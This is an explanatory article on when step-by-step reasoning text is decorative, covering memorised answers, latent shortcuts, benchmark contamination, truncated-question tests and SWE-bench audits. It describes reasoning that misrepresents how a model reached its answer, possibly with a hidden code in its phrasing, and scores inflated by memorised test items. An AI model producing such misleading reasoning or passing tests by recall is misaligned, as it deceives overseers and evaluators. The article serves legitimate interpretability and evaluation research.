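# Memorised answers and latent shortcuts behind step-by-step reasoning text

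## When a written derivation is not how the answer was found

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece. Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer a question, such as the intermediate sums for an arithmetic problem or the singer's name for a question about the singer's family. Researchers call this text a chain of thought (CoT). It usually reads like a derivation, in which each line follows from the one before and the answer follows from the last. The model sometimes reaches the answer another way, though people tend to assume it followed the written steps. It can have the answer before it writes the first line, either because it memorised the answer in training or because it combined the necessary facts internally, and still write a complete and correct derivation.

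### What happens between question and answer

A model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To choose the next token, it runs the whole text so far through a stack of layers, each of which does further calculations on the numbers from the layer below. One run through the stack is called a forward pass and yields one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again. Anything it computes without writing it down has to be computed in the numbers inside the layers, which are called activations.

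A pass goes through the layers in a fixed order and cannot return to an earlier one. When a question needs two facts and the second depends on the first, the model can combine them within a single pass only if it looks up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*). A single pass can therefore carry out only a limited number of dependent steps.

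Models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, where they predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text and their internal settings are adjusted to make the right token more probable. The text includes encyclopaedias and exam questions with their answers. Only the predicted token is scored. As Balesni and colleagues observe, a model that correctly answers a question requiring two facts therefore gets the same score whether it combined the facts or memorised the answer.

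Reasoning text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. Once the model has written "960", every later pass receives that number. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to thinking out loud, where the steps a person speaks feed into the rest of their reasoning. If a calculation has too many dependent steps for one pass, the model can continue it only through the written tokens, as the blogger nostalgebraist stresses in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*.

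None of this forces the answer to depend on the reasoning. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) writes the probability of an answer, once the reasoning is on the page, as

P(a | s₁, …, sₙ, q)

where a is the answer, s₁ to sₙ are the written steps and q is the question. The question is still there, alongside the steps. If the probability of the right answer is 0.99 whatever the steps happen to contain, the expression is as valid as ever, but the steps do no work in it.

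A model writes its reasoning before its answer, but, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts it, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". Attention, the operation through which each token takes in information from earlier tokens, connects the answer directly to the question as well as to the reasoning, so the model can answer without relying on the reasoning. *CASE* (2026), which proposes ways to make answers depend more on the reasoning, blocks the direct connection, but notes that some information from the question still gets through because the activations at the reasoning tokens already contain it.

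### Three ways to have the answer early

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a school problem as an example in *The Illusion of Reasoning*. Jack has a stack of 6 books that is 12 inches thick, and 80 pages make an inch. How many pages does each book have on average? The stack has 12 × 80 = 960 pages, so the average is 960 ÷ 6 = 160. A model can write these two steps and take its answer from the second, or it can write them but recall 160 from its training data, if the problem and its answer were there.

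Contamination is the presence of test questions, solutions or answers in a model's training data. It can leave the model with a memorised answer, which is a learned link from this particular question to 160 without any solving. The link need not depend on the exact wording. Lan and colleagues reword the problem so that Maria has a pile of tomes with the same measurements, and they argue that a model with only Maria's version in its training data can still learn a link from the meaning of the question to 160, which then also answers Jack's version. If the numbers change to 15 inches, 90 pages to the inch and 5 notebooks, the answer is 270 and the memorised 160 is wrong.

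The other example is the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" Balesni and colleagues use it to illustrate two-hop questions, which need two facts in sequence. Written out, the reasoning goes from "Imagine" to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that joins the two facts and that the question never names.

A model can name Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" in two ways without writing out any steps. One is latent composition, in which the model carries out the steps of the derivation inside the forward pass, with earlier layers getting from the song to Lennon and later layers getting from Lennon to Ono. The other is a subject-answer shortcut, which doesn't involve Lennon. If the song and Ono's name appear together in enough training documents, the model can learn to associate them directly. Yang,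 Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, point out that such an association operates regardless of which relation the question asks about. They also suggest that a model may be using a shortcut if it still answers correctly when part of the question is missing. If "Imagine" and the word "spouse" are enough to produce Ono, the model is answering without using the performer.

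The examples do not each correspond to a single route. A model may have memorised the whole "Imagine" question with its answer, for instance as a quiz item. It may also do the multiplication and division in the book problem silently, without recalling that particular problem, an ability that Lan and colleagues call a "superpower" and carefully distinguish from memorisation. In each case the model can write the same derivation and answer, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone which route it took.

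### What makes a derivation decorative

Suppose the model already had the answer, 160, before it wrote the two lines of arithmetic. Whether the arithmetic affected the final answer is a causal question. A derivation is decorative if the model would have given the same answer with different steps or none. The term comes from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to single steps that look useful but have minimal causal effect on the model's final prediction. Checking whether the steps are correct does not show whether they are decorative, because the answer may not depend on a correct derivation and may depend entirely on one full of errors.

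Removing the written steps and changing them are separate tests, and they can give different results. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of finding the square root of 144. A model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 is 144, run a procedure for square roots and match the problem to similar ones from training, and if one route fails, another can take over. In such a case, the model still gets the answer when the written steps are deleted. This shows that the model can do without the steps, but not that it made no use of them when they were present.

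Changing the steps is a better test of whether the answer depends on them. If someone edits the derivation to run 12 × 80 = 900 and 900 ÷ 6 = 150, and the model still answers 160, the answer did not come from the last line. But the model might still rely on the steps when they are correct and override them only when they are wrong. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) prefer to cut the text short rather than edit it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, they warn that the outcome of such edits depends on how the model interprets the altered text, and that the model's ability to reason without any text further confuses the result.

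*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) distinguishes four causal arrangements of prompt, reasoning and answer, which Fu, Bao and colleagues also use in *Correlation or Causation* (2025). In a causal chain, the prompt shapes the reasoning, and the reasoning alone determines the answer. With a common cause, the prompt produces both, and the reasoning has no influence on the answer. Under full connection, the prompt and the reasoning both influence the answer. In isolation, neither the prompt's instructions nor the reasoning affects the answer, which depends only on the bare question or on chance. Fu and colleagues compare this to reciting a memorised answer. A derivation is decorative under a common cause and in isolation. They add that every language model is fully connected to some extent, so its actual behaviour is probably a mixture, and "decorative" is best treated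 as a matter of degree.

Other papers use their own terms for related cases. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the model produces it after the conclusion is already certain. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning performative when a model has become strongly confident of its final answer and keeps writing without revealing it. Scalena and colleagues call steps epiphenomenal if they come after the answer has settled and leave its probability unchanged.

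Scalena and colleagues exclude every case in which the model answers correctly without reasoning text, so the idle steps they describe come after steps that contributed to the answer. A long run of idle steps at the end is therefore not evidence that the model started with a memorised answer.

### Available, obtained, misrepresented

Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims: that the model could have reached the answer without the written derivation, that it did so in a given case, and that the derivation misrepresents how it reached the answer. These claims need different evidence, and each is harder to establish than the one before.

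Availability is fairly easy to test. Researchers can have the model give its final answer with no reasoning text first, which is called direct answering, and see whether it produces 160. One correct answer may be luck, so the test needs many questions and an estimate of how often a guess would succeed. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the model's activations, and check whether it can read the answer before the model starts to write. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

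Knowing an answer early does not by itself prove that the written steps were unfaithful, and this is true of people too. A good mathematics student may recognise the book problem from last year's paper and know on sight that the answer is 160. She may still multiply 12 by 80, divide by 6 and hand in the result. Although she already knew the answer, the number she handed in came from her working. The point holds even if the comparison with a student fits a language model badly in other respects.

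To show that a model reached a particular answer without using its written reasoning, a researcher has to cut short or alter the text from that run and check whether the answer changes. The researcher can also alter the early answer in the model's activations and check whether the final answer changes with it. If altering a step in the text changes the answer, the model relied on the text, but *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that this does not prove that the model relied only on the text or that the text contains all the relevant computation.

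Showing that the text misrepresents how the model reached its answer also requires an independent account of how it did so. nostalgebraist argues that such accounts exist only for fairly simple computations, and that researchers have mostly tested the easier question of whether the answer is a function of the written text alone. That property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect the real process. A model might work something out internally and then produce both the text and the answer from it, in which case the text would be accurate even though the answer didn't depend on it. Or the answer might depend on the text in a way the words do not reveal, such as through a hidden code in the phrasing.

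Suppose a model answering the "Imagine" question has already reached the answer, Yoko Ono, before it writes that the performer is John Lennon and that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. The text is decorative either way, but it describes the model's route fairly well if the model used latent composition, and it describes a step that never took place if the model used association. Tests that only alter the written steps cannot separate these cases, because the answer would stay the same in both.

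Leaving out part of a computation is a lesser fault than misdescribing it. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful text should disclose the relevant causes but need not match the internal computation one-to-one. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a common test fails to distinguish incomplete text from unfaithful text, even though some loss is unavoidable when a computation spread across a whole network is put into a sequence of sentences.

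The derivation "12 × 80 = 960, and 960 ÷ 6 = 160" is a sound justification for 160 wherever the number came from. It misleads only someone who reads it as a record of what the model did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recalls an argument that training never justified that reading, which people adopt because they take words that accompany a process for a report on it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) treats how people interpret the text and how the model uses it as separate things to measure. A model that recalled 160 and then wrote out the arithmetic has given its reader a correct proof but very little information about whether it can solve such problems.

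## How training on solved problems produces both the answer and the derivation

Suppose a web page in the training data shows the book problem with its two lines of working and the answer, 160. In pretraining, the model predicts this page one token at a time. It can get better at this by learning to divide, by memorising the page, or by associating the question with 160.

### What one solved problem teaches

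Call the question q, the written steps s₁ to sₙ and the answer a. Training adjusts the model's settings to reduce a penalty, known as the loss. For the solution and answer on this page, the loss is

−log P(s₁ | q) − … − log P(sₙ | q, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁) − log P(a | q, s₁, …, sₙ)

Each term is close to zero if the model gave the actual text a probability close to 1, and grows as that probability falls.

Every term but the last trains the model on which solutions tend to follow which questions. Some people solve the book problem by multiplying 12 by 80 and dividing by 6. Others work out that each book is 2 inches thick and multiply 2 by 80. If the training data contain both solutions, the model learns to assign some probability to each. If they contain one solution copied hundreds of times, the model may learn to reproduce it word for word.

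The last term concerns the answer, and the model can reduce it in two ways. It can get 160 from the last step, by doing the division or copying the number at the end of the line, or it can learn a direct link from the question to 160. An answer key that prints the question and the number with no working strengthens only the direct link. Solutions that take different routes also partly strengthen this link, because their last steps differ but they all end in 160. The model learns to divide from many pages that have nothing to do with books.

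A model trained on solved problems can compute the final answer from the question, from the steps it has written, or from a mixture of the two. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) point out in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* that a model could reach zero loss in any of these ways if the training data is error-free, because the question and the steps then lead to the same answer. The training objective neither requires the model to use its written steps nor prevents it from doing so. How much the model relies on each source depends on how easy its link to the answer is to learn and how reliable that link is.

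### How solved problems get into the training data

Many of the solved problems in training data come from benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways these questions get there. Web crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files, as well as blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that repeat its questions. Developers also train on question-and-answer collections that resemble benchmarks, and some deliberately add test questions to raise their models' scores.

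Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of internet text and used it to look for 24 benchmarks. They cut each test item into overlapping 50-character pieces and labelled it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in that text. Twelve benchmarks had more than trivial contamination, and most of the matching questions appeared with the correct answer, the pairing that teaches a direct link from question to answer. The highest contamination rate was 40%, for the reading test SQuAD, but those matches need not include any question or answer. For reading tests they searched for the passage instead of the question, and SQuAD took its passages from Wikipedia.

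*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussions and model-written text can still point to the right answer after developers delete exact copies of test problems. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 models, reports some cases of this kind. The developers found Chinese translations of problems from MATH-500, a test set of competition mathematics problems, and some of these asked for a quantity derived from the original answer. They also found problems whose solutions contained the answer to an expert-level test question as an intermediate step. They removed all of these before training, but a filter that looked for shared wording would have missed many of them.

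*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports widespread reworded copies of benchmark questions in the training data of the open model Olmo 3, despite its developers' strong efforts to filter out duplicates. Further training on a realistic number of such copies also raised models' scores on questions from the same benchmark that had no copies in the added data. Memorised answers cannot explain that gain, so the models must have learned something about how the benchmark's questions work. A score inflated by contamination can therefore reflect more than memorised answers.

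Developers increasingly have models rewrite web pages as training text, which could multiply reworded test questions. An audit in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that, in the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million generated documents (0.057%) shared a run of ten words with a test question. This is reassuring only about verbatim copies, because rewriting changes the wording by design, and the count would be low even if the questions and answers had survived.

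*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) examines how many copies of a test set a model must see in training to memorise it. The researchers trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Models trained with ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

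These models had memorised text and learned little else. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less. Lan and colleagues propose a link from a question's meaning to its answer. These models showed no sign of it, but models this small may be too weak at paraphrase for the test to count against the idea.

A model that recites a solution must also reproduce it without a mistake. Language models can always choose the most probable token, or they can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that random drawing cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, it removed about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400. A strong direct link from question to answer would have made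 the drop smaller, because the model could have made mistakes in the working and still given the right number. The steep fall suggests that these models reached the answer mostly by reciting the derivation. It isn't proof, since random drawing can also corrupt the answer tokens.

### When small transformers skip their own steps

Wang and colleagues set up an experiment in which the two supports for the answer could disagree. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, on short chains of arithmetic such as

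2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The sums are modulo 97, so results wrap round like hours on a clock and stay between 0 and 96. For example, 18 − 19 gives 96. The first expression is the question, the second is the single written step, and the last number is the answer. The standard model had three layers and trained on two million chains.

The researchers then corrupted some of the chains without changing the final answer. With probability ε₂ they replaced the intermediate result in the step with a random number, as in 2 × 9 − 19 → 41 − 19 → 96. With probability ε₁ they replaced one of the two numbers multiplied in the question. Noise in the step or the question makes that part a worse guide to the answer.

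After training, researchers put a random number into the step the model had written. If the answer didn't change, they took this as a sign that the model wasn't using the step to reach its answer.

With clean data, the models used their steps. They kept using them as the step noise ε₂ rose, up to a threshold that depended on the question noise ε₁, and soon ignored them beyond it. In one training run with 1% noise in the question and 10% in the step, the model first learned to follow the step, which made it right about 90% of the time. It then began comparing the step with the question. If both led to the same answer, it gave that answer, and if they conflicted, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Later it switched to working from the question and reached about 99% accuracy. When both noise levels were 10%, the model was still comparing the two when training ended.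 With 10% noise in the question and 1% in the step, it kept following the step.

Noise explains why a model would abandon an unreliable step, but not why models trained on clean data use the step when the question would serve equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, a tendency of training to settle on the simpler of two rules that work about equally well. Getting 96 from 18 − 19 takes one operation, compared with two from 2 × 9 − 19. Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers added an operation to the question, the models tolerated more noise in the step before skipping it. When they put the short expression before the long one, the models still relied on the short one, which rules out position as the cause.

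The same bias could make a model rely less on the written steps when a problem appears many times in the training data, because recalling 160 may be simpler than dividing 960 by 6. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but one variant comes close. Its questions had the form (a − b) × c, and some could be answered without the step, because the answer is 0 whenever c is 0. Altering the step had less effect on the model's answer in a subset with many such questions than in questions in general.

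The skipping models were right about 99% of the time on test questions held back from training, so they were doing the multiplication and subtraction internally rather than recalling memorised answers. The study shows that ordinary next-token training can produce a model that writes a step but computes its answer directly from the question. Noise in real training data would have this effect only if wrong or garbled working above a correct answer were more common than garbled questions. That is plausible for forum posts and for model-written solutions checked only for the final answer, but Wang and colleagues did not measure it.

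Training does not always end in skipping. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), which also followed transformers as they learned from written steps, found that they gave correct answers after wrong steps only temporarily. It compared how often the answer was right with how often the whole text was right, and did not alter the steps, so its result is not strictly comparable with that of the arithmetic study. Even within the arithmetic study, changing only the random seed shifted the timing of the stages and sometimes changed the stage in which the model finished.

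### Memorised fragments and memorised answers

A derivation may also consist of familiar pieces, such as 3 × 3 = 9, that the model has seen in thousands of unrelated documents. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, tried to trace individual tokens of a chain of thought back to such pieces. They used OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, because they could look up how often any phrase occurs in its pretraining data.

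Their method takes the 20 tokens that the model considered most probable at a given point and ranks them by that probability. It then ranks the same tokens by their frequency in the training data and computes the correlation between the two rankings. A score near 1 means that the model's preferences closely follow the frequencies. The researchers calculate three versions:

- Local memorisation uses how often each candidate follows the words immediately before it.
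- Mid-range memorisation uses how often each candidate occurs alongside influential words from the model's own earlier output.
- Long-range memorisation does the same with influential words from the question.

In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appears in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The 5 scored 0.81 for local memorisation, 0.24 for mid-range and 0.03 for long-range. "Appearing 5" is a common phrase, and the model apparently wrote it without counting.

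When an answer was wrong, the researchers used one model to find the first faulty step and another, GPT-4o, to pick out the wrong tokens in it. They attributed each wrong token to the highest of its three scores. They did this for four tasks in their usual form and in rarer forms, with larger numbers, decimals, binary arithmetic, uncommon fruits, longer lists or an unusual rule for capital letters.

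| Task | Form | Local | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | usual | 67.3% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| | rarer | 47.4% | 29.9% | 22.7% |
| Bare formulas | usual | 51.7% | 18.6% | 29.7% |
| | rarer | 44.3% | 25.3% | 30.4% |
| Counting items in a list | usual | 52.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| | rarer | 66.3% | 20.7% | 13.0% |
| Capitalising titles | usual | 64.7% | 14.1% | 21.2% |
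| | rarer | 64.9% | 18.5% | 16.6% |

Li and colleagues write that local memorisation led to as many as 67% of wrong tokens, but their method cannot establish this. It assigns every wrong token to one of the three sources, even when all the token's scores are weak, so the shares add up to 100% whether or not memorisation caused the errors. Any model trained to predict text would also be expected to show some correlation with frequency. In faulty steps, the highest-scoring token was wrong 31% of the time, against 14% for a token chosen at random, which is better evidence that the scores measure something real.

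On the rarer forms, the model's accuracy on word problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. Binary arithmetic with large numbers is harder as well as rarer, so memorisation need not account for the whole drop. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than wrong ones on the usual problems, but lower scores on the rarer problems. The researchers take this to mean that familiar patterns help only when they fit the problem, and otherwise mislead the model. When they repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the differences were in the same direction but small. Correct steps scored 0.392 and wrong steps 0.356 on the usual problems, compared with 0.443 and 0.468 on the rarer ones.

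None of this shows that the model had the final answer in advance. A model that remembers 12 × 80 = 960 from a multiplication table and then divides 960 by 6 still relies on its written steps, as a person who knows their times tables would. The memorised product is useful in many other problems, whereas a memorised final answer of 160 is useful only for this question and makes the steps unnecessary.

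The capitalisation task separates the answer from the derivation. Asked to put well-known book titles into title case, OLMo 2 was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and only 26.7% when it wrote out steps first. Li and colleagues explain that the model can recall the titles whole, and that writing out steps gives it more chances to go wrong. If so, the model had memorised the answer but failed to use it. The written steps did affect the model's answers, since they made them less accurate.

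### From small and open models to large ones

The argument from the training objective applies to a model of any size, but the thresholds in these experiments don't carry over. In the contamination experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, which suggests that a very large model might need far fewer than 100. But training for longer on fresh text diluted the effect, more readily in a model with 93 million parameters than in one with 34 million. Developers of large models usually train for much longer, relative to model size, than the basic setting in this study. The first effect would lower the threshold and the second would raise it, and the researchers say that their thresholds may shift at scale.

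The deepest model Wang and colleagues tested in the arithmetic study had five layers. It began skipping sooner than the three-layer model, which is some reason to think that capacity makes skipping easier. But it was trained only on sums, with one written step, and the study did not include reinforcement learning.

Large models provide more direct evidence that training leaves both the answer and the derivation in memory. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four large open base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, none of which was in its input. It reproduced 80.1% of the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, each with the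 correct final answer. In the outputs printed in the paper, it also reproduced the worked solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K, and none of the four models reproduced any problems from MATH-500. A low figure doesn't prove that the training data were clean, but the figures vary so widely that one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

Qin and colleagues also rescored the models, counting every reproduced question as wrong, and ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. The lower score is a lower bound on what the model can do without memory, because it might have solved many of those questions anyway. A model that can recite a problem, its solution and its answer can also work through the steps and use them when given that problem. To find out how much its performance depends on memory, researchers have to alter the question or forbid the derivation.

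## Detecting memorised answers by shortening or altering the question

Shortening or altering the book problem can help show whether a model has memorised its answer, 160. If the text stops after "Jack has a stack of 6 books", nobody can work out what the question will be, so a model that still answers 160 has almost certainly seen the problem before. If the numbers are changed and the model still answers 160, it may well be recalling the original answer. Neither test requires access to the training data, which most developers don't release.

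### Answering half a question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut off benchmark problems after 80%, 60% or 40% of their text and had models continue them. They recorded how often a model reproduced the rest of the question word for word, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer to the original problem. They mainly compared Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 3.1.

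One MATH-500 problem is to find how many positive integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n can be any divisor of 24 except 1. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as it appears in MATH-500, wrote a full solution and gave 7. Given the same words, Llama3.1-8B made up a different question and answered that.

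The table shows the results in per cent for three base models. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and LiveMathBench is a newer collection of 100 problems.

| Test | Model | Completes question from 80% | from 60% | from 40% | Right answer from whole question | from 80% | from 60% | from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 63.8 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
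| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2 | 21.2 | 8.2 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 18.4 |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The truncated question "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" could continue in many ways, with different answers, so no valid derivation leads from those words alone to 7. If a model still answers 7, something from its training must have singled out that number, and the derivation it writes cannot be the whole source of the answer.

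The written solution may still be part of the source of the answer. Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the missing half of the question before it began the solution, so it then had the complete problem in its input and could have reached 7 by counting the divisors of 24. A restored question followed by a right answer is therefore stronger evidence that the model memorised the question than that it memorised the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, restored 17 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 when given 80% of the text, but gave the right answer to only 4. Even restoring a question doesn't always require memory, because the ending can be easy to guess. Llama restored 4 of the same 30.

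Llama3.1-8B's low answer rates on MATH-500 are a poor baseline. The model answered only 1.6% of the whole questions correctly, so it would have scored badly on partial ones even if it had memorised them. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, is a fairer comparison. It answered 43.6% of the whole questions correctly, 15.0% when given 60% of the text and 7.4% when given 40%. Unless this model has also memorised some of MATH-500, its two partial-question scores give a rough idea of how often a model can answer correctly through guessing and inference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher than both, with 41.2% from 40% of the text.

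Wu and colleagues also point to the collapse on tests released after Qwen2.5. Answer accuracy on LiveMathBench is weak evidence, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7% of the questions even when it saw them whole. Comparing AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 gives better evidence. The model solved 4 whole problems from 2024 and 5 from 2025. When it saw only 60% of each problem, it still solved 4 from 2024 but none from 2025. It also reproduced the missing text of 6 questions from 2024 and none from 2025, which fits the same pattern, though each year has only 30 problems.

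A low score on this test is weak evidence that a model has memorised nothing, because the score also depends on the prompt format and on further training. When the researchers wrapped the fragment in the official chat format, as if a user had sent it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answer rate from 60% of the text fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. Further training can also suppress recitation. In the newer Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter base model restored 43.6% of MATH-500 questions from 60% of the text, while the finished version restored 7.4%.

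### Why random rewards seemed to work

Wu and colleagues ran these tests to explain a strange result from reinforcement learning. In the form they studied, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Other researchers had found, and Wu and colleagues confirmed, that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when the scores were random or rewarded wrong answers, while Llama gained little or nothing. Either Qwen was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped, or the training was bringing out answers it had memorised.

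Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official chat format and 72.2% without it. Much of the apparent gain came from the model learning to handle that format.

To remove memory from the comparison, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers. One of the five-step problems is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

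Such long decimals are nearly impossible to hit exactly, so the researchers replaced the right-or-wrong score with a graded one:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A model that answers 8,590 loses the first half of the score and almost none of the second, so it gets just under 0.5.

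With correct scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on five-step and ten-step problems and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random scores and scores that favoured wrong answers produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the problems got longer. Inverted scores caused performance to collapse.

Random scores can help with memorised answers because the training algorithm discourages any update that moves a token's probability outside 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Random scores move the probability both ways, and the algorithm pushes it back from either limit, so on average it doesn't change. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has an effect and the average push is upwards. Random scoring therefore makes a model more likely to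 write what it was already very likely to write. Before this training began, the digits of the answers had consistently high probabilities in a sample of 100 MATH-500 problems, but the probabilities were much more spread out in the ten-step arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that their results rule out mathematical strength as the explanation. The mechanism would amplify any confident answer, including one the model had worked out, and MATH-500 differs from random arithmetic in more than its age. The restored questions remain the best evidence that memory is involved. New competition problems of the same difficulty would have been a cleaner control.

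### Coding tasks with missing information

Some benchmarks contain incomplete questions by accident. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required particular implementation details. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

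A model that passes such a test has supplied something the question did not contain, as Qwen did when given half-questions. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests checked for a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. In a passage of reasoning text that OpenAI published for this task, GPT-5.2 wrote, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2".

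The reasoning text here partly discloses the recall. It names the recalled parameter and shows uncertainty about the version, but nothing in it indicates that the model had seen the task or its solution. A reader could take the remark for ordinary knowledge of Django, which it may partly be, since the release notes describe the parameter. The model also still had to write the code, so it was using a recalled fact in a working derivation, which is very different from adding a derivation to a memorised answer for show. OpenAI prints reasoning text for only this one of the 31 tasks.

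For a wider check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the official fix, and another model checked that it had not revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini, given little more than a task's identification number, produced the corrected line of code and the exact line numbers of the change. OpenAI left reasoning models out of this part, so there is no step-by-step reasoning to compare with the recalled fixes. It also does not estimate how many of the 500 tasks the models had seen.

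OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, after questioning models about it and finding rarer and milder contamination. Frontier models' scores on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too.

### Rewording, new problems and new numbers

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how altered questions can help detect memorised answers. If a small edit changes the meaning of a problem, a model that has memorised the answer will tend to repeat it, while a model that solves the problem will change its answer. If the edit changes only the wording, a model that solves the problem should be unaffected, while one that has memorised the answer may fail. The second prediction is less reliable, because a model that links the question's meaning to its answer would still answer correctly after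 rewording. A correct response to an altered question also doesn't show that the written steps produced it, since a model that calculates the answer internally would pass too.

*Reveree* (2026) tested rewording on agents that do reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. It renamed the challenges or paraphrased their descriptions and changed nothing else. On picoCTF, a set of security exercises, the solve rate moved by no more than 5 percentage points. On a second set, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 7.7 points under both changes, Codex lost 18.8 and 12.5, and GPT-5 lost 30.0 and 25.0, so most solutions survived. Part of the drop is expected because the study gave each agent only challenges it had already solved, and an agent that succeeded by luck may fail a second attempt even if nothing has changed.

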